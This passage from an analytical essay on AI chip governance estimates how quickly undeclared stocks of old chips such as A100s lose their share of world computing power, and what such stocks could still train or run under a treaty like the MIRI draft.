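| AMD Instinct | 1.02 | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.58 | 3% |
| Total | 16.5 | 100% |

The A100s and A800s in the first row number about a million chips. Blackwell had been on sale for about a year and already supplied 18 times as much computing power.

These figures are for deliveries, and a delivered chip may wait months for a building and a power connection. Epoch AI, in an analysis of how much computing power the leading AI developers use, estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and about 16 million of them were running. Cumulative sales had passed 16 million around September, so the delay between sale and use was roughly one quarter.

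### Today's computing power by year of sale

Updating the total to September 2026 requires some estimation. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart that uses the same unit, gives full figures for the last quarter of 2025, when the five makers sold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Those sales bring the year-end total to 21 million, slightly above Epoch's round figure.

Two published growth rates are available for 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a running list of short findings, reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If that describes the total up to September, the 16.5 million became 43 million. The same list puts growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year. Applying that rate to the previous year's sales gives 45 million. Both methods draw on the same database, so their agreement shows only that the arithmetic is consistent.

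Epoch's data start in 2022, so the table's figure for earlier sales, 0.5 million H100-equivalents, is a guess. If sales had doubled every year until 2022, all earlier sales together would equal that year's, or about 0.3 million. If sales had grown by 50% a year, the earlier total would be about 0.6 million.

| Year of sale | Million H100-equivalents | Share of total, September 2026 | Share sold before this year |
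|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 0.5 (a guess) | 1% | – |
| 2022 | 0.28 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 3% | 2% |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 12% | 5% |
| 2025 | 14.2 | 33% | 17% |
| 2026, to September | 22 | 50% | 50% |

Half of all the AI computing power ever sold was less than nine months old. Chips sold before 2023, which include most A100s, made up about 2% of the total, and chips sold before 2024 made up about 5%. Subtracting failed chips would lower these shares slightly. The 2026 row is the least certain, but even if sales that year were a third lower than shown, the pre-2024 share would rise only to about 6%.

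The 10,000 A100s bought in 2021 made up 0.04% of the total at the end of 2024 and now make up about 0.007%. Their share fell to a sixth of its earlier level in 21 months, even if every chip still works. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, it ships as much computing power as all 10,000 undeclared A100s provide every three and a half hours.

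Which chips count as old also changes as new generations are released. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, which puts the H100 two generations behind the newest chip and makes it old, like the A100. That reclassification alone raised old Nvidia chips' share of the world's computing power from about 2% to about 13%. Anyone who says that old chips are a negligible share therefore has to specify which chips they mean.

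The share also depends on what the stock is compared with. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes Epoch estimates that Chinese companies held 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they use abroad. MIRI's range of 100,000 to 1 million smuggled H100s is between 0.5% and 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, but it would add between 9% and 86% to the Chinese figure. China's holdings doubled about every 11 months over those two years, while the world's doubled about every seven, so a fixed stock loses share more slowly in China.

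### The dilution formula

If the world's computing power doubles every *D* months, a fixed stock's share after *t* months is

share after *t* months = share today × 2^(−*t*/*D*)

If a fraction *f* of the old chips also fails each year, the right-hand side is multiplied by (1 − *f*)^(*t*/12).

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. This gives the widely quoted value of seven months for *D*, with a range of six to eight months. By October, Epoch had replaced this value with nine months. The earlier estimate included 2023 in its average, when H100 sales surged after the release of ChatGPT and the computing power of new chips grew roughly sixfold.

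Both trends describe sales per quarter, but the formula needs the growth of the whole stock, which can differ for a while. In 2025, sales were 2.7 times those of 2024, but the stock tripled because it had started small. If sales keep growing by the same factor for several years, the stock eventually grows by that factor too. The stock now seems close to that point, since growth of 2.6 times a year means doubling every 8.7 months. Nine months is therefore a fair value for *D* today.

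The table shows how different doubling times would shrink the share of any stock that receives no new chips. The fourth column subtracts failures at 9% a year, the very cautious rate derived from Llama 3's interruptions.

| Doubling time | Share kept after 1 year | After 3 years | After 3 years, with failures | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 30% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| 9 months | 40% | 6.3% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
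| 10 months | 44% | 8.2% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| 12 months | 50% | 13% | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| 24 months | 71% | 35% | 27% | 18% |

At the current rate, the 10,000 A100s would fall from 0.007% of the world's computing power to about 0.0005% by September 2029. The same would happen to any newer stock. If a million H100s are hidden today, their share would fall from 2.3% to 0.14% in three years.

Small differences in *D* compound quickly. After five years, a stock's remaining share is nearly four times as large with a nine-month doubling time as with a seven-month one. A forecast based on the January figure would already overstate how fast old chips' share shrinks.

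The result also depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in the same year that 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. New chips have improved more at this work than in peak speed, because the work also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. By that measure, an old stock would keep only about 1% of its share after three years. Peak speed is a better guide for training, and Epoch considers its conversions most accurate for that use.

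### Growth outweighs failure

At the current rate, three years of growth alone cuts a stock's share to 6.3%. If 9% of the chips failed each year and no new ones were made, 75% would remain after three years. Together, growth and failures cut the share to 4.7%, so nearly all of the fall comes from other people buying new chips.

Taking logarithms divides the fall more fairly between growth and failures, because the two effects multiply and their logarithms add. Growth then accounts for about 91% of the fall and failures for 9%. If 4% of the chips fail each year, which is closer to the evidence, failures account for only 4% of the fall. For chips in dry storage, they account for about 1%.

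About 60% of the old chips would have to fail every year to shrink their share of the world's computing power as fast as nine-month doubling does. No published fleet failure rate is close to that. Failures at 9% a year would matter as much as growth only if the world's computing power took more than seven years to double.

This is why Epoch can ignore retirements in its totals. It calls their effect negligible because computing power grows much faster than chips wear out. This reasoning holds for estimates of the world total or of an old stock's share of it, but it has no bearing on how many hidden chips still work.

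It also means that how long GPUs last, the focus of much of the debate about old chips, hardly affects old chips' share of the stock. That share depends on the pace of production, which could slow.

### Memory and packaging

Chipmakers join a processor to its stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a step called advanced packaging. Few companies can do this step or make HBM. Epoch AI concluded in March 2026 that advanced packaging and HBM, not the supply of processors, had been the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025.

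Newer chips do not need less memory for the same computing power. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while a B300 has up to 288 gigabytes and about 2.5 times the computing power, or up to about 115 gigabytes per H100-equivalent. Sales of computing power therefore cannot grow 2.5-fold a year for long unless HBM output grows nearly as fast or designers start to put less memory on each chip.

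Sales of computing power grew 2.7 times in 2025 despite that year's bottlenecks, which presumably kept them from growing even faster. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, and their total computing power doubled because the newer TPUs are also faster. Some of that increase may have displaced production by other chip companies, which compete for the same memory and packaging.

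### Electricity

When Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* appeared in January 2026, the chips sold so far could together draw more than 10 gigawatts. Multiplying by 2.5 to include the rest of the site, as Epoch AI does, gives more than 25 gigawatts, compared with New York State's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts.

Power use grows more slowly than computing power because chips are becoming more energy efficient. If computing power grows 2.5 times a year and efficiency improves by 40% a year, which is Epoch's trend for leading chips, power use has to grow about 1.8 times a year. If efficiency improves by 27% a year, the slower rate for Nvidia's chips, power use has to double each year. Starting from 25 gigawatts in late 2025, it would reach between 140 and 190 gigawatts by late 2028, or roughly five or six times New York State's peak demand.

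Some of this increase is under way. Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. If all of it is built on time, these two customers would account for between an eighth and a sixth of the increase. Others are building too, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. But announced capacity still has to be connected to power. If chips leave the factory faster than utilities can connect buildings, Epoch's sales figures would keep rising while more of the new chips sat idle.

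New chips reduce the old stock's share of running computing power only if they have electricity. If power became the main limit, that share would fall more slowly than the old stock's share of chips sold.

### Money

By Epoch's prices, one H100-equivalent cost about $38,000 when bought as A100s, $25,000 as an H100 and $17,000 as a B300. That fall took roughly three years of sales, so a dollar bought about 30% more computing power each year. At that rate, buyers would have to spend about 1.9 times as much on chips each year as the year before to keep sales of computing power growing 2.5 times a year.

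The largest buyers have not raised their budgets that quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the biggest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 55% growth a year. Chip sales could grow faster than this while AI took a rising share of these companies' budgets and other buyers entered the market. AI's share cannot keep rising forever, because chips need buildings and power equipment that come out of the same budget.

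Money is also getting tighter. Epoch projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow, or find partners to pay, as Broadcom did with Apollo and Blackstone. The first instalment of that arrangement was $35 billion, for one gigawatt of computing for Anthropic. If every gigawatt cost that much, the extra 115 to 165 gigawatts would cost between $4 trillion and $6 trillion over three years.

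For now, suppliers report no shortage of customers. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and related equipment reached $16.7 billion in its third quarter, 221% more than a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said the business might double again the next year. Tan has an incentive to predict strong demand, but even a doubling would be a sharp slowdown for Broadcom. If prices kept falling at the same rate, a doubling of revenue would multiply the computing power sold by about 2.6, close to the industry's present pace.

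### What a slowdown would do

Epoch sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull before Rubin, from which Nvidia had recorded no revenue by the end of its July quarter.

Growth in sales of computing power could slow moderately. If spending on chips grew only as fast as the cloud companies' capital budgets have since 2023, and prices kept falling as before, sales would roughly double each year. Once the total stock was also doubling each year, an old stock would keep about 13% of its share after three years instead of 6%.

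Even if sales stopped growing, new chips would still dilute the old stock a lot, because annual sales are already so large. Sales in the third quarter of 2026 were nearly 10 million H100-equivalents, 2.5 times the level of a year earlier. If quarterly sales stayed at that level, the world total would rise from about 43 million to 160 million in three years. Today's chips would make up 27% of the total at that point and 18% after five years.

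Old chips could become a small share of the world's computing power even if today's growth stops, but only if factories keep running at something like their present output. A treaty limiting AI development might well restrict that output.

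## What can old chips still train and run?

If a treaty cut chip production, the share of the world's computing power held by the 10,000 undeclared A100s would shrink more slowly. The cut would not change their absolute capacity, which depends on the chips themselves, how well they work together, and algorithms that have improved a great deal since 2021.

### How long a training run takes

The length of a training run is

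time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30% to 50%. At 40%, 10,000 A100s do about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so they reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in nine days. At 30% they would need 12 days, and at 50% about a week.

The table gives times at 40% for the full stock and for the 6,200 chips that would be left after five years if 9% failed each year.

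| Training run | FLOP | 10,000 A100s | 6,200 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's limit for further training of existing models | 10^23 | 22 hours | 36 hours |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 7.8 × 10^23 | 7 days | 12 days |
| MIRI draft's limit for new models | 10^24 | 9 days | 15 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 | 28 days | 45 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (2025) | 3.8 × 10^24 | 35 days | 57 days |
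| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10^24 | 46 days | 75 days |
| Ten times the draft's limit | 10^25 | 93 days | 150 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 6 months | 10 months |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 13 years | 20 years |

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but the common estimate is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP on roughly 25,000 A100s. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives a training time of 90 to 100 days, which would imply a plausible utilisation of about 31%. The 6,200 surviving chips could do 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4.

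The largest recent training runs are out of reach. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, and estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the GPT-4.5 run used between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the full stock 3 to 14 years. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest models of 2026 may have needed considerably more.

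FLOP alone is a poor guide to how good a model is, though. In the data behind *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025, GPT-4 scores 21.5 on an index that averages ten benchmarks, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores 65.9 with about a fifth of GPT-4's training FLOP. The comparison overstates the newer model's advantage, because the index favours tasks that nobody trained for in 2023 and because the newer model uses more compute per answer. Still, 10,000 A100s could supply that much training FLOP in five weeks, and it was enough for a much better model than GPT-4.

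### A real cluster of 10,000 A100s

In 2021 the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer built a cluster that closely resembles the undeclared stock. Two years later High-Flyer founded the AI developer DeepSeek, which has used the cluster to train its language models. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the cluster as 10,000 A100s, each with 40 gigabytes of memory, in about 1,250 servers.

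High-Flyer chose a cheaper form of the A100, a card that plugs into an ordinary server's PCIe slots. Nvidia's DGX servers use a faster module and join all eight chips with NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection. An and colleagues measured 220 trillion FLOP per second on High-Flyer's cards and 263 trillion on the DGX version for large 16-bit matrix multiplications. If the same gap held throughout a training run, 10^25 FLOP would take 111 days on the cards, compared with 93 on the DGX version.

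The cluster's weakest point was its network. The eight GPUs in a server shared one 200-gigabit network card, while a DGX server had nine. This matters because the GPUs must repeatedly combine their gradients, the corrections each has calculated for the model. With Nvidia's standard software, they did this at only 1.6 to 4.8 gigabytes per second. The cluster's engineers wrote a replacement that adds up the gradients on each server's ordinary processors, which raised the speed to between 6.3 and 8.1 gigabytes per second. When large language models became the priority, the engineers joined the GPUs in pairs with NVLink bridges, which raised it above 10.

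That was enough for medium-sized language models. When DeepSeek increased the GPUs training a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) from 64 to 512, each training step became 6.6 times as fast. That is 82% of a perfect eightfold gain, though the paper gives 91%. On another model, with 16 billion parameters, efficiency relative to 40 GPUs was 93% at 320 GPUs and 76% at 640.

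These tests used far fewer than 10,000 GPUs, so it is optimistic to assume 40% utilisation across the whole stock when the chips' links are this slow. GPT-4's training is better evidence that very large numbers of A100s can work together, but OpenAI presumably connected them with a much better network.

The cheaper hardware also made the cluster harder to detect because it used less power. An and colleagues report that the cluster drew just over 3 megawatts in total, including the network and other servers, although they measured power on an image-recognition model and a large language model may need more. Ten thousand A100s in DGX servers could draw up to 8.1 megawatts. A hidden cluster built the cheaper way would probably be well below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

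Old hardware also needs maintenance. In DeepSeek's cluster, the NVLink bridges alone caused 43% of the GPU errors logged in a year. Some GPUs also made calculation errors that their built-in checks missed, which could ruin a model's training. DeepSeek tested every server weekly and saved the model's progress every five minutes, so a crash erased only a few minutes of training.

### What slows a project and what stops it

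Ten thousand 40-gigabyte A100s have enough memory to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Training in mixed 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so the model would need nearly 11 terabytes, before counting intermediate results. The ten thousand chips have 400 terabytes in total, and standard software can divide the model among them so that each holds only a small part. Fifty A100s have only 2 to 4 terabytes, too little to train a model of this size without constantly moving data to and from much slower memory.

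Slow links are a more serious problem, especially for mixture-of-experts models, a design that many efficient models now use. Such a model is divided into many specialised parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. This saves much of the arithmetic, but the chips must constantly pass data to the other chips that hold the right experts. DeepSeek designed its next cluster with one network card per GPU for this reason. A hidden A100 cluster with one card per eight GPUs could train such a model, but the slower links would cancel some of the savings. If the chips were spread across several buildings and linked by ordinary internet connections, standard training methods could become too slow to be worth trying.

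Chips without FP8 can still train the same models, but more slowly. DeepSeek trained V3 partly in FP8 on H800s, which have slower links between chips than the H100. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the final run as 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 12 days on 10,000 H800s. If the run took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, each H800 averaged about 300 trillion FLOP per second. An A100, which lacks FP8, runs at 125 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit precision at 40% utilisation, so the same run would take 28 days on 10,000 A100s.

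Nvidia will eventually stop supporting the A100 in new software, but the old software will keep working on it. The owner would then have to adapt new training methods to the A100 without Nvidia's help. Several dozen developers at High-Flyer and DeepSeek wrote their own communication software, scheduler and file system for their A100s. A well-funded project could therefore probably manage, but a small group would struggle more.

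A hidden stock may also contain several generations of chips, and using them together can be slower than using only the newer ones. When chips work in lockstep with equal shares of the work, all of them wait for the slowest. Suppose an owner adds 5,000 V100s to 5,000 A100s. All 10,000 chips would work at the V100's speed, and the cluster would be 20% slower than the A100s alone. If the software and memory allowed it, giving each A100 2.5 times as much work as each V100 would make the mixed cluster 40% faster than the A100s alone. The owner could also use the V100s for something else.

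These problems all slow down 10,000 A100s in one building, but a shortage of memory or links can stop a project whose chips are few or scattered. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take the 10,000 A100s 13 years, which is too long because many of the chips might fail first.

### Models trained on older or restricted chips

GPT-4 was trained on A100s and DeepSeek-V3 on restricted chips. Both were leading models, but both are now old. DeepSeek-V3 is the more informative case because its developer had worse hardware than its American rivals and compensated with better methods. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours to train on H100s, 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3. Josephson attributes V3's efficiency to its mixture-of-experts design, a more economical form of attention (the part of a model that relates words to each other) and low-precision arithmetic.

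The best evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about the size of training runs, not the age of the hardware. Scher and colleagues put OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which the full A100 stock could supply in under seven weeks. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, needed only a week of that stock's computing. Neither figure includes failed experiments, and both companies may have used larger models to produce training data, so a hidden project with the same number of FLOP might not get the same result.

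### Running models that already exist

A hidden stock of chips can be useful without training anything, because it can run open-weight models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months, according to Epoch AI.

Running a model requires less communication between chips than training it. Each copy of the model runs on a small group of chips, independently of the other copies, so the links between groups hardly matter. Each group mainly needs enough memory to hold the model and the text it is processing.

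At one byte per parameter, which usually reduces quality only slightly, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s has 640 gigabytes, so each copy needs two servers. The 10,000 chips could then run 625 copies, each serving many users or automated tasks at once. With 40-gigabyte A100s, each copy would need three servers, and the stock could run 416 copies. Smaller models need much less memory.

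The biggest new models may be a poor fit for old servers. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* speculates that Google and Anthropic could have flagship models with tens of trillions of parameters around the end of 2026, because Google's newest TPUs come in tightly linked groups with 50 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters at one byte each would fill sixteen 80-gigabyte A100 servers, leaving almost no memory for anything else, and the slow network between servers would limit its speed. But the owner of the hidden chips would first have to steal such a model, unless its developer published it.

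### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a way of improving a model after its initial training. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Developers used this method to create reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Generating the attempts takes much of the computing, and separate servers can do it independently. They send their results to a central group of chips, which updates the model and sends back a new copy. At one byte per parameter, a copy of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 27 seconds to send over a 200-gigabit link and an hour and a half over an ordinary one-gigabit link. A project can reduce the delay by updating the servers less often, but they then spend more time generating attempts with an outdated model. The central group still needs fast links.

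This type of training has become much more important. Until recently, developers typically used 100 times as much computing on pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as on everything afterwards. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that OpenAI chose to expand the later stage because it gave better returns. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on certain science and mathematics benchmarks by about as much as they would have with ten times as much training.

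The MIRI draft accounts for this by setting a lower limit for further training of existing models, but the undeclared A100s could pass that limit in 22 hours at 40% utilisation. They would take longer in practice because generating text uses a much smaller share of a chip's peak speed. At a hypothetical 5% utilisation, they would need about a week.

Old chips are also at a greater disadvantage in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because newer chips have improved more at generating text than their peak speeds suggest. According to Epoch AI, even OpenAI could not quickly expand reinforcement learning to the scale of GPT-4.5's training. So the A100s can do reinforcement learning over weak network links, but they may be slow at it.

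### Effective compute

The same chips can also achieve more as algorithms improve. Researchers measure this with effective compute, the physical computing power multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. If a fraction *f* of the chips fails each year and the FLOP needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then

effective compute after *t* years = starting compute × (1 − *f*)^*t* × *g*^*t*

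If 9% of chips fail each year and each FLOP achieves three times as much as it did the year before, a stock's effective compute is multiplied by 0.91 × 3, or about 2.7, every year. After three years, only about 7,500 of the 10,000 A100s would still work, but each FLOP would achieve 27 times as much, so the stock's effective compute would have risen about 20-fold.

Over one year, the full stock can do 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Three years later, the surviving chips would do only 3 × 10^25 in a year, but by this formula that would be equivalent to 8 × 10^26 FLOP with the base year's algorithms, more than Grok 4's training run used. This result depends almost entirely on *g*.

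### Where the estimates of algorithmic progress come from

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Epoch AI researchers, which covers only the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023. Scher and Thiergart illustrate this rate with a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. On updated data, the Epoch AI study's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study.

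Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a different method. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training FLOP *F* as follows:

*C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*

The number *k* describes how much capability increases with extra computing, and *b* describes the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The FLOP needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

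The weak point is *k*, because it rests on only 12 models from three generations of Llama. The first two generations imply gains of five and four times a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but cannot explain it. With everything included, their estimates range from no gain to 50 times a year.

MIRI's estimate measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly others can match an existing capability with less computing. For several scores on the index of ten benchmarks, the post tracks how the smallest training run that reached each score shrank over time. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

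Two Alibaba models illustrate such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training FLOP. That is equivalent to a 40-fold gain in training efficiency in a year, though it is a single comparison within one company.

MIRI's estimates vary much more than the headline figure suggests. The yearly gain was twofold at one score and 30,000-fold at another, and the trends were often based on just a handful of models. A critic in the post's comments argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. The critic withdrew that claim after MIRI's author removed both models and the median stayed at 16, though the average fell to 44. Other objections still apply. Newer models are more likely to have seen benchmark questions in training or to have been tuned for such tests, and reasoning models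 replace some training with extra computing for each answer.

The two nevertheless made similar forecasts of the least training compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by September 2026. The author said 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP and the critic about 3 × 10^23. If either was right, a result that would have taken the 10,000 A100s five weeks in 2025 would take them two or three days a year later.

The table applies the formula to these estimates, assuming 9% of chips fail each year. It also includes the Epoch AI newsletter author's personal guess that progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times.

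| Estimate | Yearly gain | Growth in effective compute per year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further progress | 1× | 0.91× | 0.75× |
| Epoch AI study, 2024 | 3× | 2.7× | 20× |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6× | 5.5× | 160× |
| Ho and colleagues, full range | 1–50× | 0.91–46× | 0.75–94,000× |
| Epoch AI newsletter | 10× | 9.1× | 750× |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 15× | 3,100× |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 55× | 160,000× |

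The largest numbers in the last column are hard to believe as predictions. MIRI's author estimates the overall rate at 20, not 60, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. Epoch's newsletter points out that ten times a year would imply a million-fold gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two models' algorithms do not look different enough to explain that.

A very modest gain would be enough to offset failures. If 9% of the chips fail each year, effective compute grows as long as *g* is above 1.1. For chips in dry storage, where 1% might fail each year, the threshold is about 1.01.

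### Do the gains apply to a fixed stock?

The formula assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM grows with scale. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, it rose from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain from this and later improvements exceeds 20,000-fold, and the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of it on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

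This matters because a hidden stock does not grow. Developers got more out of these two improvements as they made their runs bigger each year. The owner of 10,000 A100s already has both and can't get more out of them that way without more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts progress for runs of 10^23 FLOP at 2.23 times a year. At that rate, the stock's effective compute would grow about eightfold in three years if 9% of the chips failed each year. If most of that gain came from growing runs, a fixed stock would get less.

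The evidence for this is thin, however. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the result for 10^23 is a very long extrapolation. They also did not test improvements in data or post-training.

Josephson's team tried to separate improvements that need large amounts of computing from those that don't. On a small, 165-million-parameter model, three improvements that work at any size gave a combined gain of 3.5 times. The most important improvements that need large amounts of computing can give gains of 10 to 50 times or more, and Josephson thinks such improvements account for perhaps 99% of the historical total.

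A pessimistic estimate assumes that nothing besides the three improvements, which appeared between 2016 and 2022, helped during those six years. Their 3.5-fold gain then works out to about 1.2 times a year, slightly more than the 1.1 times needed to offset a 9% annual failure rate.

The pessimistic case may be too pessimistic because training data is improving. Epoch's newsletter argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is actually better training data, and that this would explain why models improved in the year before the newsletter appeared even though training runs grew little. Training on carefully chosen data does not require more chips, although producing that data with another model does take computing.

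New methods can also suit new chips better than old ones. If a new design halves the arithmetic but the A100s' slow links cut their utilisation by a third, the owner's effective compute grows only by a factor of 1.3. A more careful formula would multiply effective compute by the change in utilisation each year, but nobody has published enough measurements on old chips to estimate that change. FP8 should not count as algorithmic progress in this formula, because it makes chips faster without reducing the number of operations.

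### Could a secret project get these gains?

A secret project can read published papers and copy open-weight models. It can also use those models to produce training data for its own models, a technique called distillation. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's performance with about 3% of its training computation.

Distillation explains part of the fast catch-up progress in MIRI's data, which includes distilled models. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude them. Including them makes more sense for an owner who wants to match an existing open-weight model, since that model is available to distill from, though the owner could also just download it. Distillation helps much less with exceeding the best available model, so the catch-up rates are probably too high for that purpose.

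The leading companies don't publish everything they know. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they spend a lot of computing on experiments to find the best training methods before a big run. It also says that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. If xAI could not get them with all its money, a hidden project may not be able to either.

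A government could run its own experiments, but these would compete with the main training run for the same chips. If experiments took half the computing time, the full stock of chips would need about six months to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. The government would also need good data, which is expensive. Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, has had more than $1 billion in revenue. A government could afford similar work, but it would have to recruit many people without revealing what the work was for.

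The right value of *g* for a secret project depends on its aim. Copying published work could take very little computing power, and the amount needed could fall fast. For a project trying to move past the public state of the art with a fixed stock of A100s, *g* would be lower, perhaps well below three times a year. Whether such a project would matter while others had far more computing power is a separate question.

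### What a ban on research would change

The MIRI draft restricts research that advances AI capabilities, enforced partly through interviews and whistleblower protections. If this worked perfectly, *g* would fall to 1 and the undeclared stock would lose effective compute as its chips failed. But it would not undo progress made before the treaty, so someone who had kept the A100s in a warehouse since 2021 could train with the best methods published up to the day of the ban.

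A partial ban would slow the growth in effective compute but not reverse it. If the ban cut the yearly gain from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, and 9% of chips failed each year, effective compute would still grow about 2.5-fold in three years, instead of 20-fold. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the draft's limit to be more capable by the time a treaty takes effect than models of that size are today.

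The harder case is when AI does the research. Scher and Thiergart think algorithmic research may be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, because it consists largely of ordinary research and engineering. If a hidden stock can run hundreds of copies of an open-weight model, those copies could do this research without any human researchers who might talk to inspectors. Epoch's newsletter expresses doubt that such research could accelerate very far without more computing power for larger training runs, and a fixed stock of A100s would face that limit. But the automated researchers would need to improve the algorithms by only about 10% a year to offset the loss of 9% of the chips each year.

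## Does the share of hidden compute matter, or the amount?

Whether the share or the amount matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. The 10,000 undeclared A100s make up only about 0.007% of the world's computing power, which is an argument for leaving them out of a chip count. But they could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in nine days, which is an argument for having inspectors look for them.

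### Why a small share might be harmless

Suppose governments mainly fear that a secret project will overtake everyone else. The project has a hundredth of the leading developer's computing power, and better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given capability to a third each year. The project would then need just over four years before it could train what the leader can train today. By then, the leader would have had four more years of new chips and better algorithms. The project might still overtake the leader with a brilliant idea of its own, but its chips alone would not be enough.

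Nvidia made this kind of argument in October 2026, after the Israeli security firm Lava detected 32 B300s in the network of state-owned China Telecom. American rules bar exports of the B300 to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, an Nvidia spokesperson put the diversion of controlled products in recent court cases at less than half of one percent. The spokesperson called this "a drop in the bucket" next to China's own computing power, and added that approved countries had tens of millions of GPUs in service. But half of one percent of 20 million GPUs is 100,000, about four times as many as OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4.

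### Proposals that only cover new chips

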